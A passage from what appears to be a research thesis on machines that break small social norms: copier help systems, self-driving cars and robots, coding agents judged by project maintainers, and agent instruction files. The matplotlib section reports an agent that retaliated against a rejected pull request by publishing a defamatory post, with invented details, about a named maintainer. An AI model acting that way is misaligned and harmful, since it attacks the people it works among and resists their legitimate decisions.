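Suchman (1993) answered Vera and Simon in the same issue with *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action*. Reeves (2021), in *Navigating Incommensurability Between Ethnomethodology, Conversation Analysis, and Artificial Intelligence*, thinks that Vera and Simon had mischaracterised her, and the thesis supports him on planning. Suchman gave plans a role as resources that people consult, argue over and cite afterwards, but denied that plans determine what people do.

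Her point about access holds even if Vera and Simon were right about the mind. A program with far better rules for processing symbols would still have received the same reading from the feeder, which was that it contained a document. To discover the other two pages, the program would have needed to ask about them or have another sensor. The success of language models does not settle the dispute about symbols. They learn from text, which consists of symbols, but they process it through numerical patterns acquired in training rather than rules a programmer wrote.

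### Suchman's later position

In the 2007 edition, Suchman left the original argument almost unchanged and added notes and new chapters. She still held that plans and similar prescriptions depend on conduct that they cannot fully specify, and that "radical asymmetries" of access severely limit interaction between people and machines. But she had become less interested in whether humans and machines are fundamentally different, and now asked how people draw the boundary between them on particular occasions and how a machine comes to look like an agent. The second question also applies to an AI agent in a chat channel, where a name and a profile picture may lead colleagues to expect a colleague's judgement.

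In *Talk with Machines, Redux*, Suchman wrote that her argument still held. She attributed the advances since the 1980s mainly to bigger networks, more data and faster processing, and saw "notably little progress" towards machines capable of social interaction. She wanted designers to work creatively with the differences between people and machines instead of hiding them.

Her judgement about progress has aged badly. She published it before chat assistants built on large language models came into wide use. These assistants hold long conversations, rephrase an explanation that someone has misunderstood, and change their approach partway through a task. Suchman wrote that fitting a plan to circumstances takes abilities that nobody can fully specify, and called this an unsolved problem for machines. Developers of language models got around much of this problem by training the models on enormous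 records of what people have written and done, instead of specifying the abilities.

### What carries over to language models

Much of the trouble at the copier came from poor interpretation, which better models can largely overcome. Given the copier's manual and a transcript of the pair's conversation, a current model would very probably infer from "So it made four of the first?" that they had more pages to copy. It could also keep track of completed steps, and so avoid sending the other pair back to copy a bound document. Having to type is not a great obstacle either. Suchman cites a study in which Julie Burke compared ways of teaching people to assemble a toy water pump. Whether the instructor spoke or wrote mattered less than whether the instructor and the learner could respond to each other.

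The records a model trains on omit what people left unsaid, such as why a longer reply in the team channel would have been irritating. A model can still infer much of this, because people elsewhere complain about colleagues who write too much. It is less likely to infer a habit particular to one eight-person team that has never discussed it.

Better interpretation does not help with evidence that never reaches the agent. In the invented team channel, the agent could read "wow, ok", and a good model might take the hint. But it might have no way to find out that two people had muted the channel, and it would not hear what they said about it over lunch. A human newcomer would probably notice some of this from faces and tone of voice, while the agent would see a channel in which nobody objected. Muting makes this worse because people who no longer see the posts can't react to them.

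Limited access can be overcome, though, as telephone support shows. O'Neill et al. describe technical support staff who help customers with faulty machines without being able to see the fault. They ask for more detail, have the customer run tests or read out values, suggest something to try, and listen to what happened. A language model can ask questions like these, which the copier's help system could not. But a customer who telephones has already noticed a problem and wants to solve it. The agent in the team channel gets no such report that its messages are too long, so it would have to suspect a problem before it could ask a useful question.

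Developers can also give an agent more information. Anthropic's Slack agent became better at deciding when to speak once it had more context, which suggests that missing information caused some of its earlier misjudgements. An office could also add microphones or cameras, but many people would find constant recording more intrusive than forty long messages. An agent's access is therefore limited partly by technology and partly by choices that people have good reasons to make.

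### Whether findings about practice can guide design

Reeves, a computer scientist who works in the ethnomethodological tradition, warns his colleagues that developers may not be able to turn findings from studies of how people make sense of each other, like Suchman's, into rules for a machine. He uses D. L. Wieder's idea that two fields can be incommensurable, meaning that their basic concepts differ so much that a meaningful exchange between them may be impossible.

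Shared vocabulary can hide the difference. AI researchers gave everyday words such as "learning" and "recognition" technical meanings, and the two senses then blended. A developer who reports that an agent recognises a team's norms may mean that it sorted a set of labelled messages correctly. An ethnomethodologist would mean something that a member does among colleagues, who can object if the member gets it wrong. Both could be using the word correctly, so the developer's report could be true of an agent that still annoys the team.

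Reeves also calls going from a study to a design a "leap", because a study has its own questions and may not lead to any particular product. Suppose a researcher finds that a team acknowledges messages with a thumbs-up. A rule telling an agent to do the same would leave out how members recognise a message that deserves a proper reply, which is what an ethnomethodologist would most want to describe.

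Reeves spends much of his paper asking other researchers questions, and he does not advise them to avoid AI. He suggests, for example, that they could learn the technical skills themselves and study how developers work. He also mentions *Conversational UX Design*, a book in which Robert Moore and Raphael Arar built findings about conversation into a framework for designers. The fields can evidently exchange some ideas, even if part of the original meaning gets lost.

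A designer could reply that a finding can be useful without becoming a rule. According to Fikes's slides, Bluebonnet drew on an analysis of inexperienced users by Suchman and her colleague Henderson. Fikes also criticises the copier's existing panel for its confusing questions about bound originals. The designers learned from the analysis where people had trouble, but not how to fix it, and several of the pairs in Suchman's films also failed to copy bound originals.

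The designer could also change the agent's surroundings instead of its rules. *Embedded resources for troubleshooting* (2016), a study that draws on Suchman's concepts, points out that each arrangement of people, technologies and spaces makes some courses of action visible and restricts others. A team channel could have a button that lets anyone mark a post as unnecessary without explaining why. The agent would then receive a reaction that people now keep to themselves, and nobody would have to put the norm into words.

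Language models also weaken Reeves's objection in one respect, because a developer can train them on examples and corrections without first writing down a rule. But someone still has to decide what counts as success. Reeves credits Suchman with showing that AI researchers had replaced the problems of design with easier ones that bore little relation to how people interact. A company that judged its agent by how few people muted it could make the same substitution, since an agent that never posted would get a perfect score.

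## Self-driving cars in ordinary traffic

Unlike Suchman's volunteers, who had agreed to use the copier and could walk away from it, pedestrians and drivers who meet a self-driving car did not agree to interact with it. They cannot give it instructions, and they usually have only a few seconds to work out what it is doing. Companies have tested these cars on public roads for well over a decade, often on camera, so the tests provide the longest record of machines breaking small norms among strangers.

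Road users follow traffic law but also rely on unwritten signals. A driver who leaves a gap may be inviting someone to pull out, and one who edges forward at a junction is usually claiming the next turn. Brown (2024), in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*, lists gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping as the basic elements of these signals. People combine them to make and accept offers, ask for something, or show that they are in a hurry.

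### The halting problem

Barry Brown, a professor of human–computer interaction, studied how self-driving cars cope with such signals in *The Halting Problem* (2023), written with Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen. Companies keep their cars' performance largely secret, so the researchers used YouTube videos that enthusiasts had filmed from the back seat. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023), they had 18 hours of footage from 70 videos and examined sequences in depth instead of surveying the whole collection. Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026), working in the same ethnomethodological tradition, explain in *Walking with Robots* that such close viewing matters because a movement can mean one thing if it comes before another person's move and something else if it comes a second later.

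The cars had most trouble with yielding. They often stopped for no visible reason, and other road users couldn't tell whether a car was giving way or stuck. Some cars seemed to be waiting for another driver, then began to move just as that driver did, which could leave everyone hesitating over who should go. Brown's videos show cars stopping for ordinary things, such as a traffic cone slightly out of place or a driver slow to enter a four-way stop.

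At a four-way stop, common in the United States, every car has to stop and the first to arrive goes first. When two cars arrive almost together, drivers decide who goes by watching who rolls forward or holds back. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Brown says that self-driving cars still take a very long time to decide, and sometimes start at the same moment as another car and then stop again. He gives no new measurements, so his remarks show that the problem persists but not how common it is.

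Brown thinks that the cars halt because their software sorts traffic into very broad categories. It may classify both a person marching in a demonstration and a person running for a bus as pedestrians, although a human driver would expect them to behave differently. When a situation does not fit the categories, the software stops the car, which its developers regard as neutral or safe. Developers call rare situations that they failed to anticipate "edge cases" and assume that their number is finite. Brown doubts this, much as Garfinkel doubted that any list of rules could be complete. His argument is weaker against software that learns from large amounts of human driving, which may handle a new situation without a specific rule for it.

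The videos are a poor guide to how often cars stop, because enthusiasts decide which drives to film and upload and may prefer impressive or embarrassing ones. The footage also dates from 2023 or earlier, and companies have changed their software considerably since then.

### A family at the kerb

In one video, a family of four stands at the kerb of a residential street in the United States, where there is no pedestrian crossing. A self-driving car approaches and slows down, and the two adults wave it on. The car stops beside them anyway and stays for 11 seconds. The family starts to cross, the car starts to move, and they jump back onto the pavement. Someone in the back seat rolls down the window and shouts, "Sorry, self-driving car!"

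Slowing down near four people at a kerb was sensible. The adults apparently took it as an offer to let them cross and declined by waving. A human driver would normally have driven on. The car stopped instead, which made it look as if the driver was insisting, and the longer it stood there, the more reasonable that interpretation became. The adults finally accepted just before the car set off.

An adult walks about 15 metres in 11 seconds, so the pedestrian would probably have been across before the car moved if they had stepped out as soon as it stopped. Because they politely waited, they were in front of the car when it moved. They also did all the adjusting, by waving, then walking, then jumping back. The passenger gave the explanation people expect after a breach, but an empty robotaxi has nobody on board to give one.

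Nobody was hurt, so collision statistics would not include this encounter, though moving off towards people in the road was arguably illegal. The four-way stop is a clearer case of driving that is legal and avoids a collision but still breaks a norm of driving. A car that stops fully and waits until the junction is empty obeys the law, but it doesn't take its turn, so the drivers around it have to decide whether to go in its place or keep waiting.

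### Who makes room

Other people often resolve these situations by getting out of the way. In *Stopping Aside*, Mlynář, Eden and Evéquoz (2023) examined how pedestrians gave way to a self-driving shuttle in the old town of Sion, Switzerland. The shuttle followed a programmed route at no more than 20 kilometres an hour and stopped at any unexpected obstacle. A trained operator was always on board. Mlynář reviewed eight hours of video from 2016 and 2017 and collected 35 cases in which pedestrians stopped walking, stepped aside and let the shuttle pass.

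The narrowest street on the route was 2.40 metres wide and the shuttle was 2.11 metres wide, which left about 15 centimetres on each side. Pedestrians coming the other way had to wait around the corner. In a slightly wider street, a family of six lined up along the wall within 7.5 seconds of appearing on camera. One boy flattened himself against it with his arms out, which made the passengers laugh. The operator raised a hand to thank the family, as operators often did when people made way.

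In another case, a man stepped aside just as the shuttle stopped, and each waited for the other. The operator nodded, and the man walked on. The researchers can't say whether the nod meant "thank you" or "go ahead", but it ended a stand-off that could have lasted much longer without a person on board. They ask who will thank pedestrians once there is no operator.

The study shows how much a human operator helped a supposedly autonomous vehicle run smoothly. It does not show that pedestrians yield more to a machine, since, as Mlynář and colleagues point out, people also step aside for ordinary cars, bicycles and wheelbarrows.

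The robots in *Walking with Robots* had no operator on board. Brown and colleagues filmed two floor-cleaning robots at a large European airport for six hours, picked out 40 incidents, and transcribed 22 short clips. One robot stopped in the path of a couple and a mother with her child. After a few seconds they walked around it, but the robot started moving again, into the mother and child's new path. The mother had to pull the child along almost at a run to get past.

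At a café, a robot headed for the gap between the first and second people in a queue. They moved apart to let it through, but it stopped and wiggled in place. The second person widened the gap further, but the robot turned away and went around the queue on the far side, so a third person had to move as well. Outside some toilets, a robot drove between a waiting couple and their bags, which they had to snatch out of its way, and later stopped in front of the door.

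These robots were good at avoiding collisions, but their sensors registered a queue only as several people standing close together. Brown and colleagues therefore argue that robots need to recognise what people are doing in a place as well as where they are standing. They chose the clips to illustrate such problems, and stress that the robots moved about without trouble much of the time.

Brown and colleagues cite studies of bystanders doing similar work around other robots, including a delivery robot trial in Pittsburgh, a cleaning robot that people had to avoid at a railway station, and delivery robots in Tallinn that passers-by freed from the snow. The researchers in Tallinn thought that the robots' cute appearance encouraged people to help. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of research on how self-driving vehicles communicate, mentions studies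 of less friendly reactions, including honking at the vehicles and "griefing" (deliberately making trouble for them). Both can be sanctions, but a honk carries even less information for a car than a comment like "wow, ok" in a team channel does for an agent.

Bystanders who never chose the system put up with much of the trouble it causes. The airport gets cleaner floors and a modern image, while a passenger who has to rescue a suitcase gets very little. The cleaners have the extra work of positioning the robots, supervising them and taking over when they get stuck. Brown and colleagues speak of "an accumulation of small frustrations" that is easy to overlook because people in public places are so good at coping with disruption. Unlike a team that can remove an annoying agent from its channel, a traveller can only walk around the robot and would seldom bother to complain.

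### Copying the other drivers

*Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving* (Landolfi and Dragan, 2018) offered an early technical answer, proposing that if all the nearby drivers are behaving in a particular way, the car should probably do the same. It might then move over for an ambulance without knowing the rule, or avoid an obstacle its sensors had missed.

Their simulated car plans a short way ahead, choosing the steering and acceleration that earn the highest total reward. It carries out the first step and then plans again. The ordinary reward favours keeping to the lane, staying on the road and avoiding other cars. Landolfi and Dragan subtract a penalty for behaving differently from other drivers:

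total reward = ordinary driving reward − β × the sum of (difference from the group's average ÷ variance within the group)

The sum covers several features of movement, such as distance travelled and change of direction, and three groups of cars: those that have passed through the car's current position, those in its lane, and those nearby on the road. β sets the overall weight given to conformity, and the variance measures how much the drivers in a group differ.

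Suppose four nearby cars are travelling at 69, 70, 70 and 71 miles an hour. Their average speed is 70 and the variance is about 0.67. At 55, 65, 75 and 85, the average would still be 70, but the variance would be about 167. The penalty for driving at 60 would be 250 times larger in the first case. The car therefore follows other drivers to the extent that they agree. If they agree on speed but are all changing lanes differently, it matches only their speed.

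In the simulations, the copying car swerved with the others around a stalled car it could not see, while a car without the extra penalty hit the stalled car. The copying car also made way for an ambulance and sped up when the other cars were exceeding the speed limit. When the researchers made the other cars' swerves irregular enough, the copying car no longer detected the pattern and crashed too.

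In a fourth scenario, three cars ahead of the self-driving car left the motorway, and it followed them although its own route went straight on. They had no shared reason for leaving that applied to it. Three drivers can easily do the same thing by chance, and Landolfi and Dragan warn that a car that tracks enough features will always find something to follow. Their method detects regularity, but not whether anyone would mind if the car stayed on the motorway.

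They then showed people videos of both cars in all four scenarios and asked how safe, embarrassed or frustrated they would feel. Judging from the statistics, there were only 12 participants. They rated the copying car higher overall, despite the wrong exit. In a second study, apparently also with 12 people, the researchers left out the crash to see whether the social benefits were enough on their own. Copying was the right choice in two of the three remaining scenarios. This time, 83% preferred to ride in the copying car and 91% preferred to share the road with it. One participant wanted to share the road with the copying car but ride in the other one. The questions covered passengers and other drivers, but not pedestrians.

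Copying other drivers would do little to solve the problems in Brown's videos, because when two road users negotiate who goes first, one has to wait while the other moves. A car that copied the others at a four-way stop would set off when they did, which is how the stand-offs began. The method suits norms that require everyone to do the same thing, and even then it needs human drivers nearby. *NormGym* tests a broader version of this learning with language models, which also have sanctions to learn from.

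### Robotaxis in 2025 and 2026

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, no longer has cars as hesitant as those of 2023. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Bindley (2025) reported that the company had been making its cars "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said that overly passive cars become disruptive and that the company needed the change to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco.

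Ludwick also pointed out that traffic rules can conflict. A driver should not cross a double yellow line, but should not obstruct traffic either. A human stuck behind a stopped delivery truck would cross the line to get around it, and Waymo's cars now do the same. They break one written rule to do what other drivers expect.

Passengers had complained about the older, more timid cars. Jennifer Jeffries, who had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos, used to avoid them for trips downtown and once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. She now finds they manoeuvre at least as well as an Uber driver. The new driving style startled Marc Schreiber at a crosswalk, when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had passed the front of it. He had preferred the cars when they followed the law strictly.

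Jeffries and Schreiber disagree partly because a more assertive car saves time for its passenger and the drivers behind it, but requires pedestrians to be more careful. Bindley quotes only a handful of people, so it's unclear how common either view is. But a company that surveyed only its customers would probably hear from people like Jeffries and miss people like Schreiber.

Self-driving cars that behave like human drivers may not satisfy people either. Cossette Drossler, who lives in San Francisco, rolls through stop signs when she thinks it is safe, and doesn't want to be stuck behind a Waymo that makes a full stop on an empty street. Yet she doesn't entirely trust the cars to judge the risk themselves, so she seems to apply a stricter norm to them than to herself. Waymo says it designs its cars to stop fully.

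In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, pulled over a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket, because state law did not yet let them cite a car without a driver. A company operator apologised through the car's speaker and promised to look into it. Waymo corrects such behaviour through software updates, which can fix a problem in many cars at once. Until an update arrives, people who live near a junction that the cars handle badly may see the same mistake every day.

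Self-driving cars continued to cause obstructions in 2026. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reported that San Francisco's mayor had contacted the state about Waymos making traffic worse on 4 July. By August the company was operating in 15 US cities, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that its cars kept meeting situations they had not been prepared for. Engineers call the safe state a car should reach when it cannot continue, usually by stopping, a "minimal risk condition". *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) proposes rethinking this idea around interaction with people.

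Waymo reported 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers have, a benefit that bystanders presumably share. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a CNN investigation that contrasted similar figures with disruption to emergency crews and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. A city could reasonably accept many awkward stops in exchange for fewer serious injuries, but it would still need to count the stops, and it shouldn't class blocking a fire engine as a minor violation.

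A more assertive car would have driven past the family at the kerb, as the parents wanted, but it might also drive past a family that was hoping to cross. Assertiveness does not help the car tell the two apart. Hannah Pelikan, one of Brown's co-authors, told Stockholm University that a car should notice when people are making space for it and then accelerate quickly to take the opportunity.

In November 2026, Waymo recalled its robotaxis for a software update because they had trouble with closed freeway lanes and with junctions where police direct traffic by hand. California had banned them from its freeways earlier that month after several incidents, including one in which a Waymo tried to pass a rolling police roadblock, as Hogan reported in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. Ignoring a police officer breaks the law and can be dangerous, so these cases are not chronic minor norm violations.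 But part of the difficulty is similar, because the car has to understand a gesture whether an officer is directing traffic or a parent is waving it on.

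## Coding agents and the standards of project maintainers

In an open-source project, anyone can read the code and propose a change to it, usually through a "pull request" on the website GitHub. The project's maintainers, many of them volunteers, decide whether to merge the change into the official version, and they often put their objections in writing. They want code that works and fits the project's conventions, such as how much code a small fix should take or where contributors record what they changed. A coding agent can therefore fix a bug correctly and still submit something the maintainers do not want.

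Automated tests mostly check whether code works, so comparing their results with maintainers' decisions should give some idea of what the tests miss. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, made this comparison in March 2026.

### METR's study

METR used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of the problem, then writes a change, which a program tests. METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). Their projects account for 95 of the 500 problems.

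The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, and 265 of the changes had passed the tests. METR used the other 31 to check whether good work was failing the tests, and found that this had happened for only one of the 27 problems involved. It therefore assumed in its main results that maintainers would refuse any change that failed the tests.

METR mixed in 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already accepted. The maintainers knew that some changes came from people, but not which ones. METR asked them to review everything as they normally would, but without the projects' usual automatic checks, which were unavailable. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any. Many projects expect tests with every change, so this favoured the agents.

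### Correcting for strict reviewers

The maintainers accepted 32 of the 47 human changes, or about 68%, even though all 47 had already gone into the project. A refusal therefore does not show that a change falls below what the project accepts in practice. To correct for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate scores 50%, meaning that the maintainers accepted its changes half as often as the human ones. The test scores need no correction because all the human changes passed the tests.

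After the correction, the models' test scores were on average 24.2 percentage points higher than their scores from maintainers, with a standard error of 2.7. This gives a range of roughly 19 to 30 points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance in which changes were chosen. Without the correction, the gap was 34.9 points. The two figures imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of the problems and satisfied the maintainers on about 23%, or 33% after the correction. According to METR, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

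The correction is uncertain because it rests on only 47 human changes. The true acceptance rate could easily be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the example model's score anywhere from 42% to 62%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The gap also differed between projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. METR had only one reviewer from pytest, so the large gap there could reflect the project's standards or just that reviewer's.

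It is also unclear why the maintainers refused a third of the human changes. The projects' standards may have changed since they first accepted that work, or the reviewers may have followed their personal taste. An agent that offends one reviewer's taste has not necessarily broken a norm, because other members of the project may not share that taste.

### Why the maintainers refused

METR asked for the main reason behind each refusal. Some changes did not fix the problem or had bugs of their own, and some broke other parts of the project. Others had poor "code quality", which covers long-winded code and code that ignores the project's standards. Only the code quality refusals can count as norm violations, since an agent that leaves a bug unfixed has failed at its task. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* emphasises that many of the refusals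 were for basic functional errors. The 24-point gap therefore overstates how often agents wrote working code that broke a project's norms.

Even the code quality class is only a rough guide to violations of a project's own norms. It includes long-winded code, which is unwelcome almost everywhere and so is weak evidence of them. It also misses some violations, because a change that had a bug and also ignored the project's standards would normally count only as a functional failure.

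Maintainers accepted changes from Claude Opus 4 barely more often than those from its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many changes that would previously have failed the tests now had only code quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality, while GPT-5 was much weaker at it than the Anthropic models. Norm violations may therefore become more prominent as functional errors disappear, but better general training also seems to reduce these violations.

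A more basic limitation of the study as evidence about chronic violations is that METR did not test whether an agent that broke a project's norm would do so again after a correction. Each model had one attempt and received no feedback, whereas a human contributor would usually read the maintainer's comments and submit a better version. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* similarly points out that these problems and their solutions often grew out of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors.

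METR did not claim that the models were incapable of satisfying maintainers, and it thought that better prompting could solve many of the problems with code quality and project standards. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and METR warned that later models might do differently. It also found that acceptance by maintainers was improving 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but called this weak evidence. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, if one counts only models that were the best available at release.

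### Newer models and real projects

*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 121 tasks and checked separately whether the code worked and whether it followed the project's norms. One task was to add an option to a function in Jinja, a tool for generating web pages and other text. The model Qwen 3.5 Flash wrote the code, added tests, updated the documentation and passed all 171 functional checks. It did not add an entry to the project's list of changes, which Jinja's contributor guide requires but the task description did not mention.

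This is a much clearer example of a minor norm violation than a typical refusal in METR's study. The code works, the harm is tiny, and many other projects have no such requirement, but the norm was in writing, so the agent could have found it. He and colleagues also count some failures that are closer to bugs. In another task, DeepSeek V4 Flash added a new text-processing method but left out the existing code's protection against malformed characters. "Flash" models are usually built for speed and low cost, so larger models might make fewer of these mistakes.

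*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises research on pull requests that people created for real projects with the coding agent Claude Code. Projects merged these less often than pull requests the same people wrote themselves, and the revisions mainly concerned bugs, documentation and project-specific standards. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites an earlier study in which projects merged most Claude Code contributions. People revised nearly half of those before they were merged, and a count of merged changes would not include that extra work.

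Maintainers also do not always explain why they reject a pull request. *Merged, Not Measured* also cites a study of 717 closed pull requests from agents, in which a third of the rejections had no visible reason. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as "slop", a common insult for low-value AI output. It found 1,786 in 76 projects, and the monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 335 in July. Maintainers gave no explanation for most of them. The stated reasons ranged from code that would not build to "looks AI to me", which does not show a contributor what to change.

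More than a thousand accounts submitted these contributions, and the typical account submitted only one. A maintainer may therefore see the same mistake every week from contributors who each made it once. Correcting one contributor doesn't stop the next from making the same mistake, unless the correction is somewhere that all of their agents will read. Raskin and colleagues counted only contributions that maintainers had labelled, and two projects supplied about 42% of them, so the figures are weak evidence about open source as a whole.

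### Instruction files

Many projects now keep a text file of instructions for coding agents, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent loads at the start of each session. A maintainer who keeps correcting the same mistake can add a line to the file, and every agent that loads it will receive the correction. The format dates from August 2025, and by February 2026 more than 60,000 open-source projects had such a file. A census of these files, *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), found at least one rule in 98.2% of projects' instructions. The most common subjects were code conventions, building the software, and how the agent should work.

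In 2025, researchers mostly described what the files contained. In 2026 they began to test whether the files help, and the answer depends on what they measure. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects. The agents solved about 2.4% more tasks with the developers' own instruction files than with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Files the agents generated themselves did not help, and raised costs by about 20%.

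That study measured success by whether tests passed, so it could not detect whether the agents' work had become more acceptable to maintainers. The agents did follow many of the instructions. When a file mentioned uv, a program for managing Python software, they used it an average of 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore recommend using the files for practices that differ from the usual ones, which include local norms.

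Instructions to use a particular tool are easy to follow, but results for instructions in general are less encouraging. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared agents' contributions to real projects with the instruction files in force at the time. Where possible, they wrote a small program for each instruction to check whether the agent had complied. Of the 2,053 instructions they could check, agents followed 54% every time, 8% some of the time, and 37% never.

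Some of this split comes from small samples, because half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant contributions. But among instructions with at least five, 86% were still at one extreme or the other. Maintainers with a rule that agents never follow would see the same breach repeatedly, even though they had written the rule down. Only 71% of a sample of the checking programs correctly tested what the instruction required, so the exact percentages are doubtful and could be too high or too low.

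A maintainer may not notice that agents are ignoring a rule. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out that configuration files have no built-in way to confirm compliance. One remedy is to turn the rules into automatic checks that run outside the model. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a test of a system called ContextCov, in which compliance was 67% when the agent only read the rules and 88.3% when such checks enforced them.

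He and colleagues tried to find a project's norms without asking its maintainers to write them. Their system, RepoNorm, collects rules from a project's guides and infers conventions from its code, then searches for exceptions. In Jinja, for example, it found that two functions return a special "undefined" value when given an empty list. Its first candidate rule was that all functions that reduce a list to one value do this. But the function that adds numbers returns zero and the one that joins text returns an empty string, so RepoNorm narrowed the rule to functions that pick one item from a list.

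Models given RepoNorm's rules met 32% to 45% more of the requirements for contributions, such as the list of changes, than models without them. About 86% of the rules in a sample were correct. RepoNorm shows that software can recover some unwritten norms from the traces they leave, but it can't recover a preference that nobody has acted on.

### Which norms can be written down

Conventions about names, file formats and required documents are fairly easy to write down and check. Voria and colleagues extracted 14,902 instructions from 621 versions of instruction files and sorted them with the help of a language model. About 69% were explicit, 59% were explicit and described a concrete action, and at most 44% met both criteria and could also be checked from the files the agent produced. For example, "Run the linter" is a clear instruction, but the finished code does not show whether the agent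 ran this program, which finds style errors and likely mistakes.

Agents can also follow a written rule too eagerly. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* reports that one agent, Codex CLI, rewrote existing code to match a rules file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those. Most maintainers would take it for granted that a style rule is no reason to break working code. Garfinkel held that every list of rules ends with an unwritten "et cetera" that covers conditions of this kind.

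Whether agents read a project's rules also depends on where the project puts them. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) notes that many projects now state in their contributor guides whether they allow AI-assisted work and whether people must disclose it. In a study cited by *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, agents without a reminder opened the file containing such a policy in only 12 of 347 runs. That count excludes AGENTS.md, which loads automatically, so moving the policy there would be a sensible first step.

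Moving the policy would help less with expectations about the relationship between contributors and maintainers. *When the Human Disappears* (Wasser, 2026) reports on a discussion among fifteen maintainers at the EuroPython conference. The organisers had expected complaints about the time it takes to review AI-assisted code, but the maintainers kept returning to the loss of human contact. Many of them enjoy teaching a newcomer how to turn a first attempt into a good contribution. Someone working with a capable agent may never realise that the maintainers would like to hear from them.

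A project could require contributors to introduce themselves before sending code. An agent could comply fully by writing a friendly introduction, but the maintainers would still have nobody to teach. They might also start to doubt introductions from real people. One maintainer in the discussion told a contributor that their work looked AI-generated, and learned that the contributor had written it themselves the night before. Fifteen people at one conference cannot represent maintainers in general, and some of them had fully embraced AI tools.

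### The matplotlib dispute

A disagreement over this kind of expectation escalated in February 2026. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts with about 130 million downloads a month. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) recalls that an agent called MJ Rathbun, running on OpenClaw, proposed a change to make the software faster. Matplotlib requires new code to come with a human who can show that they understand it, so he closed the request as a matter of routine.

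Matplotlib had also set the task aside for beginners. In a second post, Shambaugh wrote that he had spent more time describing the problem and measuring the possible gain than he would have needed to write the fix himself. He wanted a new programmer to learn from the task with the maintainers' help, and having an agent supply the code would defeat that purpose. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile and too dependent on the type of machine to be worth having, so they would not have merged it from anyone.

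The agent responded with a blog post that accused Shambaugh by name of prejudice and insecurity. It had searched through his past contributions and personal information for material, and it presented invented details as fact. In another post it listed the lessons it had drawn, including "Fight back".

Shambaugh could not tell whether a person had told the agent to attack him. The agent's anonymous operator came forward later that month and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator apologised but denied ordering the post or reading it before it appeared. The agent's instructions may still have contributed, since OpenClaw's default personality file tells agents to "have opinions" and invites them to rewrite the file as they go.

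Sending code for a task meant for beginners was a small breach, and closing the request was a mild sanction. A public attack on a named person is neither small nor a matter of local custom, so the dispute as a whole is not a chronic minor norm violation. Still, this single, unusual case shows that an agent can respond badly to a sanction even when the reason is clear. Unlike the agent that received only a "wow, ok", this one had been told that the maintainers wanted a human involved, but it treated this as an injustice rather than as information about how the project works.

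About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its post. Those readers would have read about a maintainer rejecting a useful improvement, but not why the project saves easy tasks for people who are still learning.

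## Agents that run a café and share an office

A maintainer who dislikes an agent's pull request can close it. People have less freedom to turn an agent away when it is their manager, as at a café in Stockholm, or when each of their colleagues has an agent, as at the media company Every. Accounts of both workplaces, and of a journalist's start-up staffed by agents, describe many small breaches during ordinary work. These are anecdotes from single deployments, told mostly by reporters or the companies themselves, so they can't be used to estimate how often breaches occur. For example, none gives the total number of messages the agents sent, and considerate messages are less newsworthy than breaches.

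### A café with an AI manager

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up with about ten employees, gives AI agents real businesses to run and studies what happens. It regards the safety of keeping humans in the loop as "a mirage", according to Y Combinator's company profile, *Andon Labs*. In Stockholm it signed a lease, then handed the premises and some starting capital to an agent called Mona. The company told Mona to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, work out the details itself and ask for new tools if it needed them, Brooks reported in *The barista is human* (2026).

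Mona, which then ran on Google's Gemini model, arranged electricity and internet, secured permits, wrote the menu and found suppliers. It also advertised for staff, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two people. It manages the baristas through Slack. The café opened in mid-April 2026. Hanna Petersson, a member of Andon's technical staff, said the company would have stepped in if Mona had set poor wages.

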